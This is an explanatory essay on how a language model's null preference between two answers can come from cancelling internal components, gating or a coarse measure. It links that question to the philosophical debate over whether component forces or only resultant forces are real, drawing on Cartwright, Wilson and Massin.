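# Attributing Opposing Internal Drives to a Model Whose Net Behaviour Is Null

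## What does it mean for a model's net behaviour to be null?

A language model that has to choose between two answers may favour neither. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) uses prompts that list pairs of digits, each followed by a label, such as "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B", and then give a new pair, "6,3", without its label. The unstated rule is that pairs adding up to more than 7 get the label A, so the correct continuation is A. If a model gave A and B exactly the same probability, its net behaviour on this question would be null.

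Null behaviour could arise in very different ways. Perhaps nothing inside the model bears on the choice, because training never gave it anything that detects the rule. Or perhaps one part of the model pushes towards A, another pushes equally hard towards B, and the two cancel. Someone who saw only the probabilities could not tell these cases apart. Whether drives ever literally cancel in a model, and how anyone could establish that they do, is partly an experimental question and partly a philosophical one. Philosophers have long disagreed over whether two balanced forces both exist or whether only their resultant, meaning their sum, exists.

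### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then refines the vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. A last step converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.

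A model's components can oppose one another because their outputs are added together. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the term "residual stream" for the running sum, which is the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. The heads within a layer work independently, and each adds its own vector to the sum, so one addition can be the negative of another. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons write the negative of what earlier ones had written, which would free up room for other information.

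To measure a preference between two answers, researchers choose a single number, the readout. Wang's is

R = log p(correct answer) − log p(other answer).

R is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. At R = 0 the two answers are equally probable, and at R = 1 the correct answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the other. When each answer is a single token, R equals the difference between their logits. If we ignore the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream before the logits are computed, this difference is a sum of signed terms, one for each component that wrote to the residual stream.

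Ablation and activation patching are the two standard ways to find out what a component does. Ablation removes the component's output, by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures what changes. Activation patching replaces the component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates patching with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs that prompt again but, at one layer and position, inserts the vector from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the output is now "Paris", the inserted vector was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

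Ablation and patching measure different quantities. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised network whose readout is the sum of its parts' contributions. Patching a part changes the readout by the difference between that part's contributions on the two inputs, while ablating it removes its whole contribution on the current input. A part that added −2 on every prompt would therefore show up under ablation but not under patching.

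### Three kinds of null

"Null" can mean at least three things, and a model can satisfy any one of them without the others.

The simplest kind of null behaviour is a zero readout, where the model gives both answers the same probability on a particular prompt. We can't infer from this how it would respond to a different prompt.

Another kind of null concerns the effect of an input. If changing the name on a job application leaves the readout at 3 nats in favour of an interview, the name has no total effect on the readout, even though the readout is far from zero. An input can affect the output through several routes. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) divides the effect of patching a component into a direct effect on the output and an indirect effect through later layers. If the two have opposite signs, the total can be zero. In *Revealing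 Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) construct a small network that computes d = a + b − ab. When b is 1, the formula gives 1 whatever the value of a. They found that for some inputs, the direct path from a to the output and the path through an intermediate neuron cancel, so a is active but its net contribution is zero.

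Removing part of a model may change nothing even if that part was active. Later components may make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Liu and colleagues point out that a head with a large direct contribution can therefore have a net effect near zero. The removed part may also be a group of heads whose contributions already cancelled each other out.

### Null on what measure, and over which inputs?

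Each of these nulls depends on how it is measured as well as on the model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision network, lists three choices that affect the result of an intervention but that researchers often leave implicit: the value that replaces the removed activity, the metric, and the reference distribution of inputs.

Wang's results show how much the first two can matter. In one experiment on Pythia-410M, a small open language model, setting the outputs of fourteen heads to zero moved the average readout by +0.002 nats, which is essentially null. Replacing the same outputs with their averages moved it by −0.17 nats, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. On a related task, zeroing a set of eleven heads in the same model lowered the average readout by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy from 55.6% to 64.0%. The two can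 move in opposite directions because accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer comes out ahead, so a small shift that changes the outcome on one prompt affects accuracy more than a large shift that changes none.

The choice of inputs can matter just as much. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to screen job candidates and instructed them not to discriminate. On simple prompts, the models showed minimal racial or gender bias. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. The null result was real, but only for the simple prompts. Even a change of wording can change which internal connections a model uses. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery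 of LLMs*, studied the connections GPT-2 small relies on to make verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the connections that mattered for one group barely overlapped with those that mattered for the other.

Averages can be especially misleading. If an intervention raises the readout by 1 nat on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 nat on the rest, its average effect is zero, but its effect on every prompt is large. *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2014) distinguishes two claims that are easily confused here. Neyman's null is that the average effect is zero, and Fisher's null is that the effect is zero for every individual. Fisher's null implies Neyman's, but not vice versa.

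A significance test may also fail to distinguish an absence of individual effects (Fisher's null) from individual effects that average to zero (Neyman's null). Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*, prove that in several common experimental designs with yes-or-no outcomes, a test built for Fisher's null is also valid for Neyman's. It keeps its false-alarm rate even when individual effects exist, so long as they average out. This is useful for studying the average, but it means the test will seldom detect opposite effects that balance.

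*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a model to avoid a certain word. On prompts where the model had complied, patching in late-layer activity from a run without the instruction raised the word's probability by up to 0.38. On prompts where the model had used the word anyway, the same kind of patch lowered its probability by up to 0.15. Pooling the two sets of prompts would hide much of this difference. However, opposite effects on different prompts don't show that parts of the model oppose each other on any one prompt, which is what would raise the question of balanced parts.

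### A toy example

Two hypothetical models each have two attention heads, A and B, that could affect the readout. Everything else contributes zero, and removing one head doesn't change what any other component contributes. In model 1, head A adds +2 nats and head B adds −2. In model 2, both heads add 0. The readout is zero in both models, and they give the same answers.

Removing head B has no effect in model 2, but in model 1 it moves the readout to +2, which makes one answer about 7.4 times as probable as the other. Removing head A would move model 1's readout to −2. Removing both heads would leave it at zero, as in model 2, so an experimenter who only ablated the pair together could not tell which model they had. Wang measured a real case close to model 1, in which removing two groups of heads separately shifted the readout by −0.25 and +0.29 nats, and removing both shifted it by almost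 nothing.

A model's net behaviour may be null because it has no relevant drives, because opposing drives cancel, or because one part of the network keeps another from becoming active, which is known as gating. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an example of gating in the company's model Claude. A circuit that is on by default leads Claude to reply that it lacks the information to answer. When the question concerns somebody well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that represent known entities inhibit this circuit, and Claude answers. For an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", the circuit stays on. When Anthropic's researchers activated the "known answer" features, Claude consistently said that Batkin plays chess.

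In a pure case of gating, the default circuit is off on the Jordan question, so it contributes nothing that would need to be cancelled. Real inhibition may well be partial, in which case a weakened contribution remains and the case is a mix of gating and cancellation. But an experiment can distinguish pure gating from pure cancellation. Suppose that in model 3, head A would add +2, but head B keeps it off and adds nothing itself.

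The remaining possibility is that the readout is too coarse. In model 4, head A raises the logits of both answers by 2, which makes every other token less probable, but the difference between the two logits stays at zero.

| Explanation of the null | Readout, intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active contributions cancel (model 1) | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Nothing relevant is present (model 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
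| B gates A (model 3) | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| The measure is too coarse (model 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing head B has the same result in models 1 and 3, so a preference that appears when a part is removed is not enough to establish cancellation. Removing head A distinguishes the two models, because the readout shifts to B's side if B was offsetting an active A and doesn't change if B was keeping A off. The removals also combine differently. Under cancellation, the separate effects of −2 and +2 add up to the joint effect of zero. Under gating, the separate effects add up to +2, but the joint effect is still zero. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) warns about this sort of interaction in patching, where an account of a mechanism can fit every measurement on single heads and still wrongly predict what happens when two heads change together.

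Ablation cannot distinguish model 2 from model 4 on this readout. Telling them apart requires a different measure, such as the two logits considered separately. A similar problem arises when we measure only which answer wins. Khemais gives a construction in which two parts each add −0.5, for a readout of −1. Removing either part leaves −0.5, so the answer does not change and both parts look dispensable. But patching in either part's contribution from a matched input, where it is +1, flips the answer.

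The other way to tell the explanations apart is to change the input. If nothing relevant is present, the readout should stay at zero on new prompts. If contributions cancel, they have no general reason to vary together. On another prompt, head A might add +3 while B still adds −2, giving a preference of 1 nat. A network could have a mechanism that keeps the two matched, which would make the null much more robust. If the null comes from gating, the change should be more abrupt, because a prompt that fails to activate the gate lets the gated part through at full strength. If the measure is coarse, the null may persist across many prompts and disappear only when a different measure is used.

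### Why the difference matters

The difference between models 1 and 2 matters because they may not always behave alike. Suppose that further training, for some unrelated purpose, happens to halve the output of head B. Model 1 now favours one answer by 1 nat, while model 2 still favours neither. Training could also give model 2 a preference, but it would have to create one, whereas model 1 already had a preference that head B was cancelling, so weakening head B is enough to make it affect the model's behaviour.

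The hiring results show that this question matters in practice and that behaviour alone does little to answer it. A bias that appears when the prompt becomes more realistic could mean that opposing contributions have lost their balance. It could equally mean that the anti-discrimination instructions have stopped gating the bias, or that the simple prompts never activated the relevant parts of the model. Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias to below 2.5% by neutralising the directions in the models' activity that correlate with race and gender, so the models were evidently using that information on the realistic prompts. It is still unclear whether, or how, they used it on the simple ones.

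Even a clear experimental result in favour of cancellation would not settle what to call the things that cancel. Calling them "opposing components" implies only that contributions of opposite sign go into the sum. The term "opposing drives" further implies that the model is inclined both ways at once, since a drive is a relatively stable disposition towards some kind of action or outcome. Finding that a head adds −2 to one readout on one prompt does not establish such a disposition, which would also require evidence about what the head does elsewhere.

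## Why do some philosophers accept only the resultant force?

In model 1 of the toy example, we assumed that both heads' contributions were real. Some philosophers of physics reject the same assumption about forces. If two ropes pull a crate equally hard in opposite directions, the crate doesn't move. On one view, two real forces act on the crate and cancel. On the resultant-only view, the two forces are just part of our calculation, and the only force on the crate is the total, which is zero.

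### How forces add up

A force has a size, measured in newtons (N), and a direction, so physicists represent it by an arrow, or vector. A force of one newton accelerates a one-kilogram mass at one metre per second squared. Physicists add two forces by drawing their arrows from the same point as two sides of a parallelogram. The diagonal from that point is the sum, or resultant. A force of 3 N to the north and one of 4 N to the east have a resultant of 5 N pointing between north and east, since 3² + 4² = 5². Two forces of 5 N in opposite directions have a resultant of zero.

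*Cartwright on laws and composition* (Spurrett 2001) quotes Newton's derivation of the parallelogram rule from his laws of motion. Suppose that one force alone would carry a body from A to B in a certain time, and another alone would carry it from A to C in the same time. D is the fourth corner of the parallelogram with sides AB and AC. When both forces act together, the force towards C acts parallel to the side BD, so it doesn't change how fast the body approaches that line, and at the end of the time the body must be somewhere on it. By the same reasoning, the body must also be somewhere on the line CD. The two lines meet only at D, so the body must be there.

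Newton's second law connects forces with motion. For a falling apple, with gravity F₁ and air resistance F₂ acting on it,

F₁ + F₂ = R = ma,

where R is the resultant, m the apple's mass and a its acceleration. On this standard reading, the second law is about a sum. The acceleration fixes R, but many different pairs of forces have the same R. Forster (1988), in *Unification, Explanation, and the Composition of Causes in Newtonian Mechanics*, gives the example of a cup at rest on a table. Its lack of acceleration shows that the forces on it sum to zero, but gravity of 2 N against an upward push of 2 N would give the same result as 20 N against 20 N.

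Other laws give the size of a single force. Under Newton's law of gravitation, two masses m and m′ attract each other with a force of Gmm′/r², where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Coulomb's law has the same form for electric charges. To predict how a body will move, a physicist calculates each force from such a law, adds the forces together, and puts the total into Newton's second law.

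In *The Composition of Forces* (2017), Massin distinguishes four answers to the question of which arrows in the parallelogram stand for something real. The first is that none do, because there are no forces. The second, the resultant-only view, is that only the diagonal does. The third is that only the sides do, and the diagonal is a device for calculation. The fourth, which Massin accepts, is that the sides and the diagonal all stand for real forces. Component realism covers the third and fourth answers.

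### Does nature add forces?

John Stuart Mill was a component realist. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*, he took mechanics as his model of how causes combine. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up exactly as far north and as far east as the two forces would have carried it separately. Mill concluded that each force has its full effect, and that in such cases one cause never "defeats or frustrates another".

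Cartwright disagreed in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* (1980). She argued mainly against the view that laws of nature describe facts, which she calls the facticity view. If two bodies have both mass and charge, the law of gravitation gives the force between them as Gmm′/r². Cartwright argues that this is not the force that actually occurs, because the charges matter too. Inside an atom, the electric effect is far larger than the gravitational one. Adding "if no other forces are at work" would make the law true, but then it would not help explain cases where there are other forces. On her account, a law about a single force therefore cannot be both true and widely explanatory.

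Cartwright argues that when gravity and electricity act together, only the resultant force occurs, and it is neither the gravitational force nor the electric one. She calls the idea that both forces exist and add up to the total a nice story but "just a metaphor". People add the numbers that represent forces, but "Nature does not 'add' forces." Rowbottom thinks that component forces do exist, but notes in *On Component Forces in Physics* that a simple way to motivate Cartwright's claim is to appeal directly to Newton's second law.

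Cartwright argues against Mill that a body that always heads north-east never travels due north, so a northward motion cannot be part of what it does. If equal pulls act on the body from opposite sides, it does not move, yet on Mill's account they have moved it several feet to the left and several feet to the right. The separate effects are even harder to find in her example of a carbon atom. The electric potential alone would produce three energy levels, but an interaction involving the electrons' spin splits the lowest into three. Five levels therefore occur, and the original lowest level isn't one of them.

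These examples do not establish Cartwright's conclusion. Wilson (2009), in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces*, shares that conclusion but points out that Cartwright's case against Mill is about motions, and two causes can be parts of a larger cause even if their effects are not parts of a larger effect. Wilson also notes that Cartwright assumes that the resultant exists, and that refuting one account of how components relate to resultants does not refute them all.

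Spurrett defends a different account. Bertrand Russell argued in 1903 that forces do not truly add, because the components are not parts of the resultant. Ernest Nagel replied in 1963 that Russell's notion of a sum was needlessly narrow. A total length contains the lengths that make it up, but other sums are just the value of some function of the things combined. Spurrett compares Cartwright to a bank customer who expects a withdrawal to consist of the very notes and coins she paid in. The comparison shows that a sum need not contain the things added, but not that those things still exist. Wilson observes that on some accounts of how things combine, they cease to exist when combined.

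Lewis Creary's 1981 reply to Cartwright separates laws of influence from laws of action. Laws of influence, such as the law of gravitation and Coulomb's law, specify which forces arise in given circumstances. Laws of action, such as the second law, specify what motion those forces produce. The law of gravitation is then true of the two charged bodies, because it describes a force that really acts on them, while another law covers how they move. Creary reads the second law as a claim that the whole set of forces together produces an acceleration in the direction of their mathematical sum, and he considers the resultant a fiction.

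When Cartwright reprinted her paper in 1983, she conceded that Creary "may well be right about resultant and component forces". She still objected that his scheme does not generalise, because outside mechanics there is seldom a general law for how influences combine. For example, if both the temperature and the concentration of a liquid mixture are uneven, engineers have to add a special correction to the usual law of diffusion. Spurrett answers that laws of influence can be true even where nobody knows the matching law of action. Cartwright's objection also does not rule out component forces within mechanics, so philosophers who accept only the resultant force need a better argument than hers.

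### Too many causes

Wilson's argument is that if components and resultants both existed, there would be too many causes. Two causes overdetermine an effect when each is sufficient for it, as when two bullets strike a man at once and either would have killed him. This may happen occasionally by coincidence. Wilson argues that it would happen routinely if the following five claims were all true of forces that act together:

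1. The resultant exists.
2. The components exist.
3. The resultant is distinct from the components, both individually and jointly.
4. The resultant is sufficient to produce the acceleration.
5. The components are jointly sufficient to produce it.

Claim 1 rests on the second law and on our experience of pushes and pulls. Claim 2 rests on the way physicists explain motion, by citing several forces at once. Claim 3 rests on the principle that forces with different sizes or directions are different forces. A 5 N force to the north-east is neither a 3 N force to the north nor a 4 N force to the east, and one force is not identical to two. Claim 4 follows from the second law, and claim 5 from the principle that lets us calculate a motion from the separate forces. Together, the claims imply that accelerations regularly have two sufficient causes, which Wilson thinks is not credible.

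Wilson compares this to a problem in the philosophy of mind. A feeling of thirst and the accompanying brain state each seem sufficient to make someone reach for water. Many philosophers reply that the two states are identical, or so closely related that they don't compete. Wilson argues that no such reply works for forces. Components cannot be parts of the resultant, because a component can be larger than the resultant. When a 20 N push opposes a 10 N push, the resultant is only 10 N. The resultant also isn't related to its components as red is to scarlet. Anything red must be some particular shade of red, but a resultant can exist without more specific forces, as it does when only one force acts.

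The component forces might cause the resultant force, which then causes the acceleration. The causes would then form a chain, so the acceleration wouldn't be overdetermined. Wilson replies that a component force produces an acceleration directly when it acts alone, so we should expect it to do the same when it acts alongside other forces. This is the weakest step in her argument, because a force that acts alone is also the total force. Its behaviour therefore fits equally well with the view that only total forces produce accelerations directly.

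Wilson gives two reasons why, if one kind of force has to go, it should be the components. Her theoretical reason is that the second law, as physicists usually state it, mentions a single force. If the law were about many forces that act as if they were one, she would expect textbooks to warn readers, as they do when they explain that an object's centre of mass may lie where there is no matter. She also appeals to experience. Someone slowly losing a tug of war feels a pull with one strength and one direction. If a magnet in your hand jumps towards another magnet, you feel one force, rather than a magnetic force and a weight. Wilson thinks that we sometimes feel a resultant without feeling its components, but never the reverse.

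Andreas Hüttemann raised another objection, which Massin calls the overcounting problem, to accepting both kinds of force. According to the second law, we should add up all the forces on a body. Suppose gravity and air resistance on an apple sum to 1 N. If the resultant is another force on the apple, we must add it too, which makes 2 N and predicts twice the true acceleration. But this new sum would also be a force, and adding it makes 4 N, and so on.

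Hüttemann's objection is no reason to prefer the resultant, since rejecting resultants solves the problem just as well. Like Wilson's argument, it also assumes that the resultant is wholly distinct from the components. The total on a restaurant bill is a real amount, but nobody adds it to the prices of the dishes, because it already includes them. Massin avoids both objections by denying that the resultant is wholly distinct from the components. He identifies it with whichever components are not counteracted.

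### What are laws about single forces about?

Wilson offers two answers to the question of how physicists can use the law of gravitation to explain the motion of a charged body if component forces don't exist. The law might hold only when other influences on the motion are negligible. It could still help to explain cases where several influences matter, because what each would do alone determines, as a matter of law, what they do together.

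Massin objects that this restricts a physical law on philosophical grounds, since Newton's law contains no such condition. The restriction would also be severe. Forster points out that a similar condition in Cartwright must exclude other gravitational forces too. The Sun attracts the Moon about twice as strongly as the Earth does, so the law of gravitation would not hold between the Earth and the Moon.

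Wilson's alternative is that the law describes how a stable disposition shows itself. Two masses would have a disposition that shows itself as a force when isolated and as something other than a force when other influences are present. The law could then be true in every case. Massin replies that we know what a force is, but have no idea what these other manifestations are. The word "force" in the law would also change its meaning between situations. Both of Wilson's answers require her to define the difference between isolated and combined circumstances without mentioning several forces acting at once. Massin grants that she could accept these difficulties if overdetermination were the only alternative.

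Even on the dispositional account, each influence on a body makes its own real contribution when several are present, and laws of composition connect these contributions with the outcome. Wilson denies only that the contributions are forces, which is a much weaker claim than that nothing real corresponds to the separate terms in the sum.

The resultant-only view also makes it hard to assign responsibility. In Massin's example, Tybalt pushes Romeo towards a cliff with a force of 20 N, while Juliet pulls him back with 10 N, and Romeo goes over. We want to say that Tybalt's force moved him and Juliet's did not. On the resultant-only view, there was a single force of 10 N towards the cliff, which belonged to neither of them. Wilson could say that Tybalt and Juliet each made a contribution of some other kind, but until we know what these contributions are and how they combine, we can't say how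 much each mattered.

### What Newtonian models use

Dethier, in *Forces in a true and physical sense* (2021), challenges the premise that the second law is about the resultant. We can apply the law to each force separately, work out the acceleration due to each, and then add the results. Wilson objects that a body cannot have more than one acceleration at a time. Dethier responds that Newton, Euler and Lagrange all assigned several motions to one body, and that physicists still assign a body both a linear and an angular acceleration. The modern example is imperfect, because moving along a line and turning are different kinds of motion, and nobody doubts that a ball can do both. But it still shows that the practice of physics doesn't require us to read the second law as Wilson does.

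Using a body's total acceleration to decide which forces are real is also a problem, because the total depends on the frame of reference. Measured from the ground, a falling apple accelerates towards the centre of the Earth. In a frame that covers the whole solar system, its acceleration is slightly different because the Earth is accelerating too. If the real force were whatever matched the total acceleration, the causes of the apple's fall would depend on which frame we chose. A frame for the whole universe would avoid this, but Dethier notes that no Newtonian model uses one.

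Newtonian models, however, need component forces to account for a body's effects on other bodies. By Newton's third law, whenever one body exerts a force on another, the second exerts an equal and opposite force on the first. Suppose two magnets pull a nail at right angles, one with 3 N and the other with 4 N. The nail pulls back on them with 3 N and 4 N, and nothing experiences a 5 N reaction to the resultant. A model with a single 5 N force would predict the nail's motion correctly but leave out what happens to the magnets. Different sets of components with the same sum can therefore affect the rest of the system in observably different ways.

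In the nineteenth century, Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and astronomers soon found Neptune. He proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. In 1882 Simon Newcomb argued that no planet could have the required effect on Mercury without causing other changes in the orbits of Mercury and Venus. Dethier points out that this reasoning depends on a rule that every force in the model must belong to an interaction with a particular body. If astronomers had been free to add any force that gave the right total, Mercury's orbit could never have become evidence against Newton's theory of gravity.

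I think this is the strongest argument for component forces, although it does not refute Wilson outright. Dethier allows that there might be purely metaphysical reasons to believe in resultants, and draws mainly on gravity. A defender of the resultant-only view could also agree that each interaction is real but deny that it is a force. But Wilson already concedes something close to this by appealing to dispositions.

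### A body at rest

Suppose the two ropes each pull the crate with what we would normally call a force of 50 N. On the resultant-only view, there is no force of 50 N on the crate in either direction. Spurrett thinks this makes the crate's behaviour impossible to explain. In his own example, a body with both mass and charge hangs motionless above the ground. A component realist can explain why it doesn't fall, since an upward electric force balances its weight. He argues that Cartwright can't explain this, because on her view no forces act on the body.

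Wilson replies that a force of zero is still a force, much as a temperature of zero is still a temperature. Newton's second law then explains why the crate stays still, because a resultant of zero produces an acceleration of zero. Massin finds this hard to accept, since a force must have a direction and a zero vector has none.

Even if zero forces exist, they explain only why the crate is at rest, not how it differs from a crate with no ropes attached. The resultant is zero whether each rope pulls with 50 N or 5,000 N, but if someone cuts one of the ropes, the crate will accelerate much faster in the second case, and a crate without ropes won't move at all. Philosophers who accept only the resultant force therefore have to explain these differences without saying that two forces act on the roped crate. Wilson suggests that the situations differ in how things are arranged and in their potential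 energy, which becomes energy of motion once one side gives way. She offers the same sort of explanation for the strain that evenly matched arm wrestlers feel in their hands.

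## What distinguishes two balanced forces from no force?

*The Metaphysics of Forces* (Massin, 2009) argues for component forces using the example of two equally strong arm wrestlers. At first their hands merely touch. Then both push as hard as they can, say with 200 N each, and nothing moves. The resultant force on their hands is zero both before and during the contest, yet it is natural to think that something has changed.

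Someone who believes only in bodies and their motions would deny that two balanced forces differ from no force, so Massin looks for a change that even they must accept. In a deadlocked arm-wrestling match, if one wrestler's arm vanished, the other's would fly towards the table, whereas before the contest it would have stayed roughly upright. The other arm has therefore gained a disposition, a property that consists in what a thing would do under certain conditions, although it has not moved. Massin's other example is a pair of magnets in contact whose attraction slowly fades. They stay where they are, but a knock that would have left them together at the start would separate them at the end.

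### From a changed disposition to a force

The argument has four steps:

1. A system's disposition to move can change without any motion inside the system.
2. When it does, something in the system must make it true that the disposition has changed.
3. So the system has changed in some respect other than its motion.
4. The best candidates for what has changed are forces.

Step 2 comes from David Armstrong's argument against Gilbert Ryle. Armstrong thought that if a glass is fragile, something about the glass itself must make it true that it would break if struck. On the view he attacked, calling the glass fragile is just saying how it would behave if struck, and nothing about the glass has to make this true. Massin needs only Armstrong's claim, and leaves open whether what makes it true is itself a further disposition.

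The resultant force on the hands was zero all along, so it cannot account for a difference between before and after. If forces have changed, they must be component forces. The argument shows that the resultant alone does not fully describe the forces, but it does not show that the resultant is unreal.

One might object to step 1 that something did move, because muscle fibres contracted. Massin replies that the argument concerns medium-sized things, and that forces at this scale may well reduce to motions at a smaller one. He adds that if dispositions also change without motion at the smaller scale, the objector will have to look for motion at an even smaller scale, and so on without end. This reply works better for muscle fibres than for skin, which visibly flattens when two people press their hands together, so the wrestlers are an imperfect example of change without motion and the magnets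 are a better one.

### Could something other than a force have changed?

A philosopher who accepts only the resultant force can grant the first three steps and reject the fourth. The wrestlers' muscles are tense, and the magnets have lost some of their magnetism. These changes in the bodies determine what the resultant would be if one arm vanished or something knocked the magnets. Wilson prefers to cite potential energy. She also argues that the burden of proof lies with her opponents, who must show that only component forces could explain the difference.

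Massin anticipates the appeal to potential energy. He accepts that energy-based and force-based mechanics are equivalent, but gives three reasons to treat forces as more basic. First, energy-based mechanics starts from the principle of least action, which identifies a system's path by comparing it with other paths between the same end points, and critics have often complained that this makes motion look purposeful. Second, we can feel forces, as pressure on the skin, but not energy. Third, energy is the capacity to do work, and a force does work when it moves the thing it acts on, so the definition of energy depends on the concept of force.

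These reasons are not decisive. Wilson thinks we can experience differences in potential energy. She could also define potential energy by the work a force would do if it acted alone. That definition does not require several forces to act at once.

However, the appeal to energy still needs a separate quantity for each component force it replaces, with the same size and direction as that force. In a simpler case, two springs hold a block between them. Each has a stiffness of 1,000 N per metre and is compressed by 5 cm, so we would normally say that it pushes on the block with 50 N. Each stores 1.25 joules, but the total of 2.5 joules does not tell us how the block would move if someone removed the left-hand spring. For that, we need the right-hand spring's energy and the rate at which it falls as the spring expands. That rate is 50 joules per metre, which equals the 50 N force with which the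 spring pushes on the block.

Wilson can still insist that this quantity belongs to the spring and isn't a force on the block. But she already accepts that each influence on a body makes its own contribution, so she and Massin would both explain the balanced block by two opposing contributions and disagree only about what kind of thing those contributions are.

Jessica Wilson attributes another, less successful argument for component forces to Alastair Wilson. Suppose a vehicle accelerates to the left exactly as the left-hand rope alone would accelerate the crate. From the vehicle, the crate with two ropes seems to accelerate to the right, as if only the right-hand rope were pulling it. Jessica Wilson replies that, from a suitably chosen vehicle, the crate would seem to accelerate under any force. A crate with no ropes would also look the same from the original vehicle, so the argument doesn't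 explain how the two crates differ.

### Residualism

Massin's 2017 theory, which he calls residualism, explains what happens to the resultant if both component forces are real. On this theory, every force has the power to accelerate the body it acts on and the power to prevent an equal and opposite force from doing so. It always exercises exactly one of these powers, depending on whether it meets an opposing force. The resultant is whatever force is left uncountered.

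Suppose an apple that weighs 1 N hangs from a branch. The branch pulls it up with 1 N, and each force prevents the other from accelerating the apple. Nothing is left over, so there is no resultant. Now suppose the apple is falling and air resistance pushes it up with 0.4 N. Massin divides the weight into a 0.4 N part that the air resistance counters and a 0.6 N part that it doesn't. The 0.6 N part is the resultant, and it accelerates the apple.

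Residualism avoids overdetermination because the resultant is the uncountered part of the weight. The apple's acceleration therefore has only one sufficient cause, and there is no extra force to add to the sum.

Wilson had argued that components cannot be parts of a resultant, because they can be larger than it. *When Forces Meet Each Other* (Massin, 2011), an early draft of the theory, instead makes the resultant part of a component. Wilson denies that this makes sense on any ordinary understanding of "part". But in her own best attempt to extend the word to forces, one force is part of another if it has the same direction and is no larger. A downward force of 0.6 N would then be part of a downward force of 1 N.

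Forces at an angle to each other are harder to handle. Take a force of 3 N to the north and one of 4 N to the east, whose resultant is 5 N. Massin divides each of them into a part along the line of the resultant and a part at right angles to it:

| Force | Part along the resultant | Part across it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 N north | 1.8 N | 2.4 N to one side |
| 4 N east | 3.2 N | 2.4 N to the other side |

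The two sideways parts cancel, and the forward parts add up to 5 N. On this account, the northward force is responsible for 36% of the acceleration and the eastward force for 64%.

Massin also denies that a force can be present but idle. If Newtonian mechanics holds, a sorcerer who wants to stop a lone force from accelerating a body, without removing that force, must introduce an opposing one. The first force is then no longer alone, and it exercises its other power.

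### Shares of responsibility

Suppose Tybalt pushes Romeo towards the cliff with 20 N while Juliet pulls him back with 10 N, and Romeo falls. Residualism allows Massin to say that Tybalt is wholly responsible for the fall. A case without resistance helps show why this needs a theory. If Samson helps Tybalt by pushing with 10 N and nobody pulls back, the resultant is 30 N, and Samson is responsible for one third of it and Tybalt for two thirds.

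When Juliet opposes Tybalt, the resultant is 10 N, so the same method gives Tybalt a share of 20/10 (200%) and Juliet a share of −10/10 (−100%). These make no sense as shares, because nobody can be responsible for more than 100% of something or less than 0%. According to residualism, Juliet's pull and half of Tybalt's push prevent each other from moving Romeo. The remaining 10 N comes entirely from Tybalt, so his share is 100% and hers is zero.

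Massin argues that Juliet's pull made a difference to Romeo's acceleration without contributing to it, a distinction drawn from Elliott Sober. Massin uses this distinction to answer the objection that Juliet must bear some responsibility because Romeo would have accelerated faster without her. If his mass is 50 kg and nothing else affects his motion, he accelerates at 0.2 metres per second squared with both forces acting, and would have accelerated at 0.4 with Tybalt's alone. Juliet's pull made this difference only by preventing part of Tybalt's push from having its effect. It helped to cause the reduction in Romeo's acceleration, but not the acceleration that remained.

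Sober thinks that the two coincide in Newtonian mechanics, where a force's contribution is the acceleration it would cause if it acted alone. Tybalt's would be 0.4 and Juliet's −0.2, which add up to the correct total. Massin objects that these figures do not give shares, because in general we cannot divide one vector by another. But he makes an exception for vectors along the same line, as Tybalt's and Juliet's are. Dividing each of theirs by the total gives 2 and −1 again.

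I think this shows only that signed contributions are not shares. If £20 goes into a bank account and £10 comes out, the balance rises by £10, and the withdrawal is part of the explanation of the rise, though nobody would call it a −100% share. In the toy example, head B contributed −2 to the readout in this looser sense, although a countered force contributes nothing in Massin's stricter sense.

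Residualism also apportions responsibility less precisely than Massin claims. Suppose Tybalt pushes with 20 N, Samson pushes with 10 N, and Juliet pulls back with 10 N, leaving 20 N. If Juliet countered Samson's push, Tybalt is wholly responsible for the remainder. If she countered half of Tybalt's push, he and Samson are equally responsible. We could divide the loss in proportion to the two pushes, which would make Tybalt responsible for two thirds of the remainder, but the theory gives no reason why we must. When Massin discusses two forces that partly point the same way against a third, he concludes only that the resultant is what remains of the two together.

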